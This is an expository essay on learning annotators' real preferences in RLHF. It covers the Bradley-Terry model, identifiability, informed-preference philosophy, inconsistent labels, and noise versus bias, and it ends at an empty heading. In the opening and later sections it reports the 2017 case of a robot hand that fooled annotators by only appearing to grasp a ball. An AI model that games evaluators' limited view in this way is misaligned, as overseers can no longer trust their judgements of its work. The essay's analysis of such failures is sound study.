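# Learning what annotators truly want from noisy or biased feedback

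## How preference labels are turned into a model of values

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. People called annotators compare pairs of outputs and mark the better one. A reward model, usually a neural network, learns to predict their choices and gives each output a score. Developers then train the AI system to produce outputs that score highly. They use RLHF when nobody can write the goal as a formula, which is the case for most of what people want from an assistant or a robot. But annotators overlook things and mistake some wrong answers for right ones. Researchers in machine learning and statistics therefore ask whether they can infer annotators' actual values from faulty judgements.

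OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), an announcement of joint work with DeepMind, describes an early case of this difficulty. Annotators watched video clips of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object, and picked the better attempts. The hand ended up between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to be grasping. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe the object as a ball and write that annotators sometimes believed the hand was holding it. The annotators rated this behaviour highly, and training reinforced it. OpenAI's researchers fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines into the scene so that annotators could judge depth. The fix was easy because the researchers knew what had happened and which visual cue the annotators lacked.

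### From comparisons to a trained policy

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a 2017 paper by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, introduced the pipeline behind the robot hand and set the pattern for later work. The pipeline starts with a policy, the rule an agent uses to choose its actions or outputs. At first these choices are random. The software cuts the resulting behaviour into clips one or two seconds long and shows an annotator two of them. The annotator can prefer one clip, call them equally good, or decline to compare them, in which case the software discards the pair. Most annotators were contractors who had a one- or two-sentence description of the task and typically spent three to five seconds on each pair.

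The reward model learns from these answers. It assigns a number to each moment of behaviour, adds up the numbers over a clip, and adjusts itself until the clips that annotators tended to pick have higher totals. Meanwhile, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, which improves a policy by trial and error, changes the policy to raise the total predicted reward. The new policy behaves differently and so supplies new clips for the annotators to compare, which restarts the cycle.

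A simulated robot learned to do backflips from only about 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour of an annotator's time, and about 70 hours of simulated experience. OpenAI staff also spent two hours writing a reward formula for the backflip by hand, and found the resulting backflip less elegant than the one learned from comparisons.

Other tasks in the 2017 experiments had a true reward, such as a game's score, which the researchers hid from the agent and used afterwards to check what it had learned. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. The agents did less well on Atari games. In Qbert, agents trained on human feedback never got past the first level, and Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of the game may be confusing to judge.

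The steps are the same for language models, with text in place of video. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the usual order in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians. A developer takes a model that has already learned to predict text and trains it on good answers written by people. The model then produces several responses to the same prompt, and annotators compare them, which is often much easier than writing an ideal answer. One of the survey's examples is a question about who the president of South Africa is. One response was "Jacob Zuma"; the other named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The annotator preferred the second. The label does not record whether the reason was the correct name, the caution or the extra length. Only many comparisons in which these features vary independently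 could separate their effects.

The reward model is commonly a copy of the language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Policy training then maximises

average score − τ × (distance from the starting model),

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the probabilities of the model's responses have shifted, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is there because the reward model has only seen responses of the kind that annotators compared. A policy that wanders far from them can find responses that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them.

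Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, using a 2023 method called direct preference optimisation. This method still relies on the same assumption about how annotators choose.

### The Bradley-Terry model

A choice between two outputs is not a score, and something has to connect them. The usual connection is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items by paired comparison:

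P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(r(A) − r(B)))

The left side of the equation is the probability that an annotator picks output A over output B. On the right side, r(A) and r(B) are scores that represent how much the annotator values each output and can't be observed directly. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability, which is one half at z = 0 and approaches 1 as z grows. The positive rationality parameter β sets how consistently choices follow the difference in score. When β is close to zero, the annotator picks each output about half the time, and when β is very large, the annotator almost always picks the output with the higher score.

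The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also gives an older form that is easier to work with by hand. Each item has a positive strength p, and the probability of preferring A to B is p(A)/(p(A) + p(B)). Substituting p = e^r gives the formula above with β = 1.

Suppose 100 annotators compare outputs A and B, and 80 choose A. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable. For a single pair, those scores predict that exactly 80% of annotators choose A. The odds are 80 to 20, or 4 to 1, so A must have four times the strength of B, and the gap in score at β = 1 is ln 4, about 1.39. Gaps add up along a chain of comparisons. If 80 of 100 annotators also prefer B to a third output C, the gap between A and C should be 2 ln 4, which corresponds to odds of 16 to 1, so about 94 annotators in 100 should prefer A to C. This additivity allows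 a reward model to score outputs that no annotator compared directly, but real annotators' choices may not follow it.

The 80 votes determine only the product β × (r(A) − r(B)), so the estimated gap depends on β. It is about 0.69 if β = 2 and 2.77 if β = 0.5. A careless annotator with strong preferences and a careful one with mild preferences can produce identical data, so it matters a good deal if β differs between people or questions. The votes also leave the level of the scores undetermined, since adding 10 to both r(A) and r(B) doesn't change the difference. Christiano and colleagues noted this and rescaled their rewards to average zero. With language models, annotators compare responses to the same prompt, so the added constant can differ from prompt to prompt. A response with a score of 3 is therefore not necessarily better than a response to a different prompt with a score of 2.

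How we interpret the 20 dissenting votes also depends on an assumption. All 100 people may value A more, with 20 choosing B by mistake, or those 20 may actually value B more. The basic formula uses a single r for everyone, which, as Liu and colleagues point out, treats all annotators as sharing one preference mechanism. The formula therefore treats the dissenting votes as errors, but we cannot tell from the votes alone whether that is right.

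The fitted gap also depends on what kind of errors the model assumes. In their experiments, Christiano and colleagues adjusted the plain formula by assuming a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, because people make some mistakes however obvious the right choice is. In the example where 80 of 100 annotators choose A, random answers contribute 5 of those votes, so the other 75 must come from the 90 considered answers. The odds among those are 75 to 15, or 5 to 1, which raises the fitted gap from ln 4 to ln 5, about 1.61. If 96 annotators had chosen A, the plain formula would give a gap of about 3.2, but no finite gap would match that share under the adjusted formula, which never predicts more than 95%.

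### What perfect conditions would allow

Under ideal conditions, the method recovers what annotators value, or at least everything about it that matters for choosing the best policy. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues proved the underlying result in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), and Lang, Foote and colleagues restated it in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). If annotators see everything that happens and choose between courses of action by the Bradley-Terry formula, with a known β and with returns (total rewards) in place of scores, then unlimited comparisons determine the return of every possible course of action up to one added constant.

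The argument is short. With unlimited comparisons one knows the exact probability that annotators prefer any course of action to any other. The logistic function never gives the same output for two different inputs, so one can run it backwards and obtain the difference in return:

G(A) − G(B) = (1/β) × ln(P/(1 − P)),

where G is the return and P the probability of preferring A to B. Set the return of one course of action to zero, and the differences supply all the others. The best policy is the one with the highest average return. Adding a constant to every return changes every policy's average by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best.

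If β is unknown, the returns are also determined only up to a positive multiplier. The multiplier doesn't change the best policy either, but it does affect training with the penalty described earlier, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving τ. The reward for each step is still ambiguous, because shifting reward between earlier and later steps can leave the comparison of totals unchanged. The comparisons give no information about events that could not occur in the environment where the annotators watched the agent.

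The result depends on annotators making mistakes. If an annotator always picks the course of action with the higher return, the choices reveal the order of the returns but not the distances between them. Those distances matter when a policy must choose between a certain, middling outcome and a coin toss between the best and worst outcomes, because the better choice depends on whether the middling outcome is closer to the best or the worst. The distances can be inferred from the annotator's mistakes, provided that mistakes become rarer at exactly the rate the formula assumes as the difference in return grows. Skalse and colleagues warn that results of this kind "rely very heavily on the precise structure of the decision noise" and on infinite data.

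So the guarantee needs three things of the annotator:

- The annotator sees both outputs, or both courses of action, in full.
- The annotator understands what they show.
- The annotator errs less as the gap in value grows, at the rate that the logistic function prescribes.

The robot hand example broke the first condition because, from the camera's position, a hand in front of the ball looked like a hand around it. Annotators comparing two clips that look alike will split evenly, so the fitted gap between the clips will be zero. More labels from the same camera would not change that. This is the simplest case of partial observation, where annotators cannot see something relevant to their choice.

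Lang and Forré illustrate the second condition with an annotator who can see every line of an attempted mathematical proof but still cannot tell whether it is correct. As for the third, the 10% correction of 2017 was made because real mistakes do not die away as the formula requires. Lang and colleagues call the choice model false in practice but also optimistic, and expect real annotators to cause problems at least as bad as those that appear under it. The recovery result establishes that comparisons are a rich enough kind of data, but it seems best not to assume that actual annotators supply data of that kind, since there is evidence on each condition that they sometimes do not.

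### Human labels, AI judges and automatic checks in current training

The 2017 pipeline used one source of judgement. Developers now combine three, choosing which to use roughly by how easy the answer is to check.

Automatic checks cover tasks with a definite right answer. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) names mathematics and coding as the usual areas, where a program can compare an answer with a known solution. The developers of the language model *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) use rule-based checkers for logic, code and instruction following, and AI models as checkers in science and mathematics. But according to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), the version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 that was trained only on rule-based rewards mixed languages in its answers, so its developers added training on example answers and preferences in the final stages. Liu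 and colleagues likewise regard checkable rewards as a complement to human feedback, because checking correctness does not cover helpfulness, safety or tone.

AI judges do much of the scoring on open-ended tasks. Often the judge applies a rubric, a list of explicit criteria, and the developer combines its verdicts into one reward. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes AI judging as the dominant way of evaluating models. The Bradley-Terry model is still used here. For tasks without a checkable answer, the *Step 3.5 Flash* team uses a reward model that writes out its reasoning before comparing a response with a fixed reference. The team trains it on preference pairs with a logistic loss like the one for ordinary reward models.

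The large AI companies still use human labels. Anthropic reports in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that crowd workers help improve its models through preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* and Google's (2026) summary of Gemini's training data both list human-preference data among the material for the later stages of training.

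Some systems now use human labels to calibrate AI models that score outputs. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), annotators rated responses on five-point scales and compared them with a fixed response. The developers used these labels to calibrate a reward model, which supplies the training signal, and a judge, which runs evaluations. They recalibrated the judge periodically so that it would not drift from human preferences as the policy changed. This method can score far more outputs than annotators could read. But because it calibrates the judge to agree with annotators, the judge can also repeat their mistakes. A judge that agreed perfectly with the annotators of 2017 would also have rated the robot hand highly.

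## What annotators truly want

The annotators who rewarded the robot hand plainly made a mistake, since they wanted it to grasp the ball. With most labels it is harder to say what the annotator wanted beyond the choice itself. Suppose an annotator marks response A as better than response B. A developer who hopes to train on what that person truly wants could mean any of the following:

- The choice made: the annotator picked A, and there is nothing further to recover.
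- The informed preference: what the annotator would prefer on understanding the facts that bear on the choice.
- The preference after ideal reflection: what the annotator would prefer with complete information and an unlimited ability to think it through.
- The annotator's good: what would benefit the annotator, whether or not they would ever prefer it.

Philosophers and economists drew these distinctions to explain what makes a person's life go well. Some theories equate welfare with getting what one prefers, and Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, groups them by whether they count actual, informed or ideal preferences. Other theories define welfare without reference to preferences. On an objective list theory, for instance, health, education and friendship benefit people whether or not they want them.

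Informed and ideal preferences differ in degree. An informed preference requires accurate information about the options and a fair amount of consistency, and Fumagalli allows the amount to vary with the person and the choice. An ideal preference requires full information and consistency.

### Four test cases

The candidates often agree. These cases show where they come apart:

| Case | Choice made | Informed preference | After ideal reflection | Good for the person |
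|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers a confident wrong answer | The wrong answer | The right answer, if they wanted a true one | The right answer | Nearly always the right answer |
| Enjoys flattery and knows it is flattery | The flattery | The flattery | Could go either way | Theories of welfare disagree |
| Smokes, believing the risk is negligible | Smoking | Not smoking | Not smoking | Not smoking, on most theories |
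| Had no view until asked | Whatever they clicked | Possibly none | A view that the reflection itself produced | One option may be better even so |

The smoker comes from de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, who imagines a person who would not smoke if they knew what it does to their health. Should an AI help them to smoke? De Font-Reaulx leaves the question open, but the same paper has a formula that makes clear what a correction would change. With a single consequence x, it reduces to

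V(o) = r(o) + (V(x) − V(not x)) × (P(x given o) − P(x given not o))

Here V(o) is how much the person values an outcome o overall, and r(o) is how much they value it for its own sake. The rest of the formula is the value they place on the consequence, multiplied by how much they think o raises its probability.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the smoker values smoking itself at 3 and a serious illness at −50, with good health at zero. If they believe that smoking raises the chance of illness by one percentage point, smoking is worth 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 to them, so they smoke. If the true figure is 20 percentage points, it is worth 3 − 10 = −7. On this picture, a person's informed preference is the one they would have if they kept their basic values, here the 3 and the −50, but used accurate probabilities.

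Similarly, an annotator who prefers a confident wrong answer wants a true answer and takes the confident tone as a sign of truth, which it sometimes is. (The next section reports how strongly a confident tone affects annotators' judgments.) If they knew the answer was wrong, they would no longer prefer it.

Flattery is different, because the enjoyment belongs in r(o) and the annotator has no false belief about it. Their informed preference is therefore the same as their choice, so a developer who wants to discard the label needs another standard, which ideal reflection might supply. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes preferences as layered, with immediate wants at one level and longer commitments about what sort of person to be at another. Someone can enjoy praise and also wish to be a person who takes criticism well, and reflection might favour that wish or leave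 them content with the praise. If the standard is instead what is good for the annotator, theories that identify welfare with pleasure will tend to favour the flattery, while a theory that counts self-knowledge as a good will not.

An annotator can recognize praise as flattery, however, without knowing what it leaves out. If the flattering response to a business plan omits a flaw that would make the business fail, the annotator lacks a fact after all, and the case is closer to the smoker's.

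### Informed desire and its critics

Philosophers developed the idea of informed preferences to fix a problem with a simpler view. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) starts from that simpler view, that something is good for me if I desire it. The view fails because I may desire a drug without knowing its long-term effects. The obvious fix is to count only what I would desire if I had full information about it.

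But information is little help to someone who can't understand it, and reading about a life doesn't show what it is like to live it. Later versions of the theory therefore also require the ability to understand the facts, experience of the alternatives, and rationality in choosing means to ends. In the 1970s, Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts, a process he named cognitive psychotherapy.

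By this stage the informed self may have little in common with the actual one. Shemmer's example is an uneducated labourer whose informed counterpart has learned mathematics and come to love proving theorems. The counterpart's wish to tackle a hard problem tells us little about what would be good for the labourer. Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that the informed self should advise the actual one. On his account, a person's good is "what he would want himself to want" if he considered his actual situation with full and vivid information and without errors of reasoning. The informed mathematician could then recommend something other than mathematics to the labourer.

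David Sobel and Connie Rosati argued in the mid-1990s that nobody could be fully informed in the required sense. In Shemmer's summary of their objection, a fully informed person would need to know how events feel from inside every life open to them, and some of these perspectives exclude one another. For example, nobody can experience a religious service as a believer and an unbeliever at once. Rosati also pointed out that a person might not regard the informed adviser as really them, and so might see no reason to listen.

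Shemmer adds that the adviser needs some standard for turning their own desires into ones that suit the actual person. Telling the adviser to be benevolent doesn't help, because being benevolent means promoting the person's well-being, which is what the theory was supposed to define.

These objections apply most strongly to ideal reflection as a target. Fumagalli defends informed preferences but considers the ideal version untenable. An annotator can appreciate that a response cites a nonexistent study without having lived another life. This less demanding standard is an advantage for training AI systems, since the informed preference differs from the annotator's choice only where missing or false information explains the difference.

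### A working criterion for error

The informed preference suggests counting a label as an error if the annotator would withdraw it on learning a relevant fact. Fumagalli describes a similar approach that the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel developed for consumers. In Bernheim's later version, a choice is a mistake if the person's understanding of the options conflicts with the information available to them, and they would have chosen differently without that misunderstanding.

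Bernheim and Rangel also considered choices that change with irrelevant features of the setting, such as the wording of a question. Their approach leaves open which option is better for the person unless someone can show that a choice was a mistake. It ranks one option above another only when people never choose the second while the first is available.

The criterion for labels relies on several premises. The annotator must care about something the fact bears on, and must still care about it after learning the fact. There must be a definite answer to what they would do. We must also be able to tell facts from other things that can change people's minds, such as nagging or charm. These premises held for the robot hand, where a second camera would have shown annotators the gap between the hand and the ball, but they hold less well in other cases.

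Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite psychological evidence that the order in which people receive information influences their choices. An annotator who learns that response A contains a wrong date, and then that response B omits a safety warning, might have preferred a different response if they had learned these facts in the reverse order. Bernheim and Rangel's approach suggests that a cautious solution would be to count the label as an error only if the annotator would withdraw it whatever order they learned the facts in, though this leaves more labels undecided.

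Information can also change the person who receives it. Shemmer imagines someone whose fully informed self undergoes a religious conversion that the evidence permits but does not require. The convert would like the actual self to follow, but it would be odd to say that the actual self had been wrong all along. Shemmer therefore requires advice that the actual person could, at least in principle, reasonably accept. Similarly, an annotator who read a thousand accounts of fraud might come to find jokes about scams offensive, and it would be hard to say whether they had learned something about the jokes or had simply become more sensitive. The criterion is more reliable for small, specific facts, such as that a program crashes or that a quotation is invented.

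The hardest question may be who decides which facts are relevant. Suppose an annotator would mark down a piece of medical advice after learning that an AI, not a doctor, wrote it. One developer might call this a prejudice, because the advice is equally accurate either way. Another might say that people are entitled to care who advises them. Fumagalli quotes the economists Ben McQuillin and Robert Sugden, who call notions like complete information "inescapably normative". The example supports their view, because deciding which facts count requires a normative assumption, meaning an assumption about which behaviour is a mistake, and developers cannot infer it from the labels alone.

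### Whether the criterion needs an inner rational agent

Economists who study irrational choices often treat departures from standard rational choice theory as mistakes, and try to reconstruct what people would have chosen had they reasoned correctly. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) call this preference purification and argue that it implicitly treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell that causes the errors. If no such agent exists, there may be no underlying preferences to reconstruct.

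Some machine learning research makes the assumption they criticise. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) assume that people have true preferences that cognitive bias can obscure, and they try to learn what a person would express without the bias. One of their examples is the Linda problem, a classic experiment in which people read about a former student activist named Linda. Most people judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. This cannot be correct, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

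Fumagalli replies to Infante and colleagues that informed preferences don't require an inner agent, because the conditions on them concern information and consistency, not the psychological process behind a preference. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification in a similar way, with an account of rationality based on whether a person's attitudes fit together rather than on how the person reasons.

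To correct an annotator's belief about whether some code runs, a developer needs only the annotator and the error message. Correcting a framing effect is harder. As Ghafouri and colleagues note, people choose differently between medical treatments when they read "90% survival rate" than when they read "10% mortality rate", although the two phrases carry the same information. No missing fact shows which choice was the true one, and in such cases purification seems to need a rational agent to consult.

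Inconsistency is sometimes easier to resolve. Fumagalli cites experiments in which people who had preferred A to B, B to C and C to A were willing to revise their choices once they noticed that these preferences were circular. When people's valuations of something vary with how the question is worded, researchers may still be able to set upper and lower limits on what it is worth to those people.

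### Labels with no preference behind them

The criterion depends on finding a judgement that a fact would overturn, but someone who had no view until asked may have no judgement to overturn. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that this happens often enough in RLHF to undermine the usual reading of the data. They draw on a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated. Many seemed to have answered without having a stable opinion.

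Ghafouri and colleagues divide annotators' responses into four kinds and propose ways of detecting each:

- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference and responds because the task requires it. The test is to ask again later. For choices between two outputs, one can compute the share of repeated questions that an annotator answers the same way, and a share near one half is what guessing would produce.
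- A constructed preference is one that the annotator puts together on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. The test is to change the wording while keeping the meaning, and see whether the answer changes.
- A measurement artefact results from a fault in the task or in the way the annotator carried it out. Reversing the order of the two responses can reveal it, as can a rating that makes no sense, such as a high score for a response that merely repeats the question.
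- A genuine preference survives these tests. It also tends to agree with the annotator's answers to related questions and to predict what they actually choose.

They recommend that developers drop non-attitudes or give them less weight, elicit constructed preferences more carefully, fix the task that produced an artefact, and train on genuine preferences.

These checks cannot catch annotators who consistently understand a question differently from one another. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another, emotionally supportive. Both will pass every consistency check, and their disagreement will look like a difference in values. To detect the different interpretations, researchers need interviews or statistical comparisons of how different groups respond to the same items.

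Ghafouri and colleagues drew evidence from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses from 1 to 100. They found 44 cases in which an annotator scored the same response from the same model at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine preference that had not yet settled. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

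All 44 cases were inconsistent to begin with, so the proportions do not mean that 57% of all labels are non-attitudes. The classification also relied partly on the content of each exchange. Wild swings in the scores for a greeting counted as a non-attitude, while swings on a controversial question were more likely to count as a constructed preference. The finding that inconsistent scores for greetings were all non-attitudes is therefore partly a result of the method.

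A second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. When annotators rated two prompts with the same meaning but different wording, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points on a 100-point scale. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of it. This figure of 16.7% comes from only three pairs of prompts, so it is better evidence that wording can have large effects than of how common those effects are.

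Responses of this kind are a bigger problem when they are biased in one direction than when they are pure noise. Pure noise would only pull the estimated gap between two outputs towards zero, much as ties do. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

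Part of this pattern may come from the scale, since an annotator who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Consistency also doesn't prove that the annotators were right. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether filtering or reweighting by consistency would produce better reward models.

Ghafouri and colleagues also consider whether a richer statistical model, perhaps with separate parameters for each annotator, could account for inconsistent answers. For example, it could treat someone who picks A in 75% of contexts as weakly preferring A. They accept this interpretation for many constructed preferences, but object that the model would also assign a weak preference to someone who has none or who is reacting to the wording. Inattention is another possible explanation, but they reply that the inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass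 attention checks.

Their argument is most convincing for vague or value-laden questions, and they agree that annotators probably have stable preferences where one response is clearly better. When preferences are constructed, it may be misleading to speak of recovering what the annotator wants at all. A well-informed annotator can judge a neutral answer one way when thinking about balance and another way when thinking about evasiveness. Kanwal and Tran go further and describe eliciting a preference as one of the influences that form it, so the way a developer asks the question affects the answer.

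### Annotation as a survey

Survey researchers have long dealt with this difficulty. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* that RLHF mixes survey research with content moderation, since it combines many people's judgements to determine what a system may say. They examine how developers choose and instruct annotators, and find that current practice falls short of established survey standards in several respects. It is often unclear whether the questions measure what they are meant to measure, which population the annotators represent, how developers should combine their answers, and what the result means.

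*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias et al., 2025) lists survey errors that remain however many labels are collected. For example, a sample may come from the wrong population, and respondents may tend to agree with whatever they read or to favour the first item on a list. Only random sampling error shrinks as the data grow. Rodemann and colleagues conclude that developers should rely less on observed behaviour and more on explicit principles, because people are better at stating rational principles than at following them. Someone must still choose those principles, so the difficulty shifts to that choice.

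Instructions also make it less clear whose preferences the labels record. D'Alonzo and colleagues point out that developers tell annotators how to interpret good behaviour, then filter out or merge their disagreements. If the guidelines say to prefer cautious answers to medical questions, an annotator who picks the cautious answer may be reporting the company's preference rather than their own.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, shows that much depends on the role annotators are supposed to play. They may be extending the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. They may be supplying evidence, either about a fact or about their community's views. Or they may have some authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how the system should behave.

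The wording of a question often hints at which of these roles annotators have. Asking "Which best fits company policy?" suggests that they are standing in for the designers, while asking whether most people would find an output offensive suggests that their answers are evidence about the community. When annotators stand in for the designers, their errors are judged against the designers' informed preference, and what the annotators themselves want hardly matters.

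### Whether developers should correct annotators at all

Some people who discuss AI safety would accept a system that learned human values with the biases left in. They argue that such a system would still share most human values, so it would probably keep people safe and give them time to work out their values more carefully. Trying to correct the biases could also go wrong, and might replace a familiar human bias with a stranger error.

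This seems reasonable for taste and emphasis. If annotators like slightly longer answers than they would on reflection, little is lost. It works less well for false beliefs. None of the annotators valued the appearance of grasping, so the robot hand did not learn a biased version of their values. De Font-Reaulx adds that the more outcomes an AI system can affect, the more accurately it must represent what people value. An error that spoils a playlist could matter a great deal in a system with wider powers. Horter and colleagues also point out that users often accept a language model's answers without much questioning, so biases learned from annotators can spread to many other people.

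The opposite worry is that correcting annotators is paternalistic. According to Fumagalli, some economists and philosophers object that informed-preference theories lead to unjustified interference in people's lives. Horter and colleagues concede that their own method carries this risk. It uses a language model to estimate whether a human preference reflects a cognitive bias, and reduces the preference's weight accordingly. They reply that they reinterpret preferences only in situations where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally.

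Their reply is convincing for the Linda problem, where logic determines the right answer. It is weaker for the sunk cost fallacy, another bias they study. Someone who sits through a bad film because they paid for the ticket may be reasoning badly, or may dislike leaving things unfinished.

Coyne's distinctions help show when overruling annotators would wrong them. If a developer asks annotators which of two answers states the correct dose of a drug, they are giving evidence about a fact, and the developer does not wrong them by checking the dose and overruling them. If the developer instead convenes a representative panel to decide how blunt an assistant should be, the panel's decision gives the developer a reason to comply even if the developer disagrees with it. Coyne thinks a lone annotator lacks this authority, which requires a representative group and probably the developer's consent.

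An annotator who knowingly enjoys flattery is therefore a harder case than one who trusts a confident wrong answer. Overriding the preference for flattery for the annotator's own good would be paternalistic. But the annotator's label also affects the answers other users receive, and those users did not choose to be flattered. A developer might discount the label for the other users' sake without claiming to know what the annotator truly wants.

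The withdrawal criterion partly answers the paternalism objection because the annotator makes the final decision. A developer can show them the missing fact and ask again, and their original choice still counts if they keep it. The annotator loses this safeguard if a developer or a model only predicts what they would say, because they have no chance to disagree.

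## Random noise and systematic bias in annotators' judgements

Developers often respond to careless labelling by collecting more labels, which corrects only some errors. A misclick is as likely to harm one answer as another. Errors like this, with no fixed direction, are noise, and they average out as labels accumulate. Bias is error that goes in the same direction in similar cases, so it remains however many labels a developer collects, as it did with the robot hand.

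### What more labels can fix

Let p be the share of annotators who would choose answer A over answer B if nobody slipped. Suppose that each of them, independently, makes the opposite choice by accident with probability ε. Answer A then gets the votes of those who prefer it and don't slip, p(1 − ε), plus the votes of those who prefer B and do slip, (1 − p)ε. Together these come to

observed share = (1 − 2ε)p + ε.

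If ε is below one half, 1 − 2ε is positive, so a higher p gives a higher observed share. A p of one half gives an observed share of one half, so the noise never changes which option has the majority. With p = 0.8 and ε = 0.1, the observed share is 0.74, and the fitted gap in the Bradley-Terry model (at β = 1) falls from 1.39 to about 1.05. The 10% rate of random answers that Christiano and colleagues assumed in 2017 is equivalent to ε = 0.05, since half of all random answers match the annotator's real choice.

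With more labels, the observed share varies less by chance. Its standard error is about 4.4 percentage points with 100 labels and 0.44 with 10,000. More labels don't reduce the pull towards one half, but anyone who knows ε can correct for it by solving the formula for p.

Suppose that A is a plain, correct answer, and B is a confident answer containing an error that only 30% of annotators notice. All the annotators want a correct answer, but only the 30% who notice the error choose A. The rest choose B, so the fitted gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, in favour of the wrong answer. Collecting more labels makes this wrong ranking more certain. A single annotator picks A 30% of the time, a majority vote of 11 annotators picks A about 8% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 does so less than once in 10,000.

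Noise can do similar damage when it affects some answers more than others. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer a detailed proof to some third answer, and 70% prefer a short summary to that same answer. If annotators mistakenly choose the answer they don't prefer 30% of the time when judging the proof, because it is hard to follow, but never when judging the summary, then 62% will appear to prefer the proof to the third answer and 70% the summary. The reward model will rank the summary higher unless somebody compares it directly with the proof.

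### Differences in values

As noted in the first section, dissenting votes may reflect different values rather than mistakes. *AI alignment is a human problem*, a UK AI Security Institute paper by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, therefore lists biased judgement and contested values as separate obstacles to supervising AI systems.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when annotators want different things, a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on their pooled comparisons ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average win rate in head-to-head contests. The result also applies to other kinds of "hidden context", the paper's term for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is, what instructions they followed or what mistakes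 they tend to make. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair compared equally often, and a reward model flexible enough to give each answer any score.

Suppose annotators rank three responses to someone who wants feedback on a short story: a blunt critique, a balanced review and generic praise. Sixty percent rank them in that order. The other 40% dislike bluntness and rank the balanced review first, the praise second and the critique last.

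| Response | Against the critique | Against the review | Against the praise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt critique | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Balanced review | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Generic praise | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The balanced review ranks first, although 60% of annotators prefer the critique to it. The fitted scores put the review about 0.31 above the critique, which implies that 58% of annotators would prefer the review. Without the generic praise in the pool, the critique would rank first, so the ranking depends partly on which other responses the developer included.

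Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count can also give people a reason to misreport their preferences. The 60% could put their favourite, the critique, on top by pretending to prefer generic praise to the balanced review. That would cut the review's average to 40%, below the critique's 60%.

The balanced review may still be the better choice if the majority only slightly prefer the critique and the minority hate it. But the comparisons don't record how strongly anyone feels. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions and whose users mostly come from well-off families. Most would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose including the information annoys each of the well-off 80% by one unit and benefits each of the other 20% by 10. Its average value per user is then 0.2 × 10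 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, yet it loses 80% of comparisons. If the benefit were only 2, the average would be −0.4, but the comparison results would be the same. They prove that no method using only comparisons can always recover the order of the average values.

The recovery result described in the first section doesn't solve this problem. It relies on inferring the distance between two outputs from how often annotators err, but here the 80:20 split reflects how many users are well off.

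If hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every answer, the learned order matches the order of average values under mild conditions. This theorem generalises the result about random flips, but it doesn't hold when some answers divide opinion more than others. In a simulation, Siththaranjan and colleagues gave answers average values between 0 and 1. Annotators agreed about every answer below 0.8, but above that, half of them valued an answer at double its average and half at zero. An answer with an average value of 0.9 therefore wins only half its comparisons, while one that all annotators value at 0.7 wins 80%. The fitted reward model closely followed this share of comparisons won, known as the Borda count.

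### Confident tone

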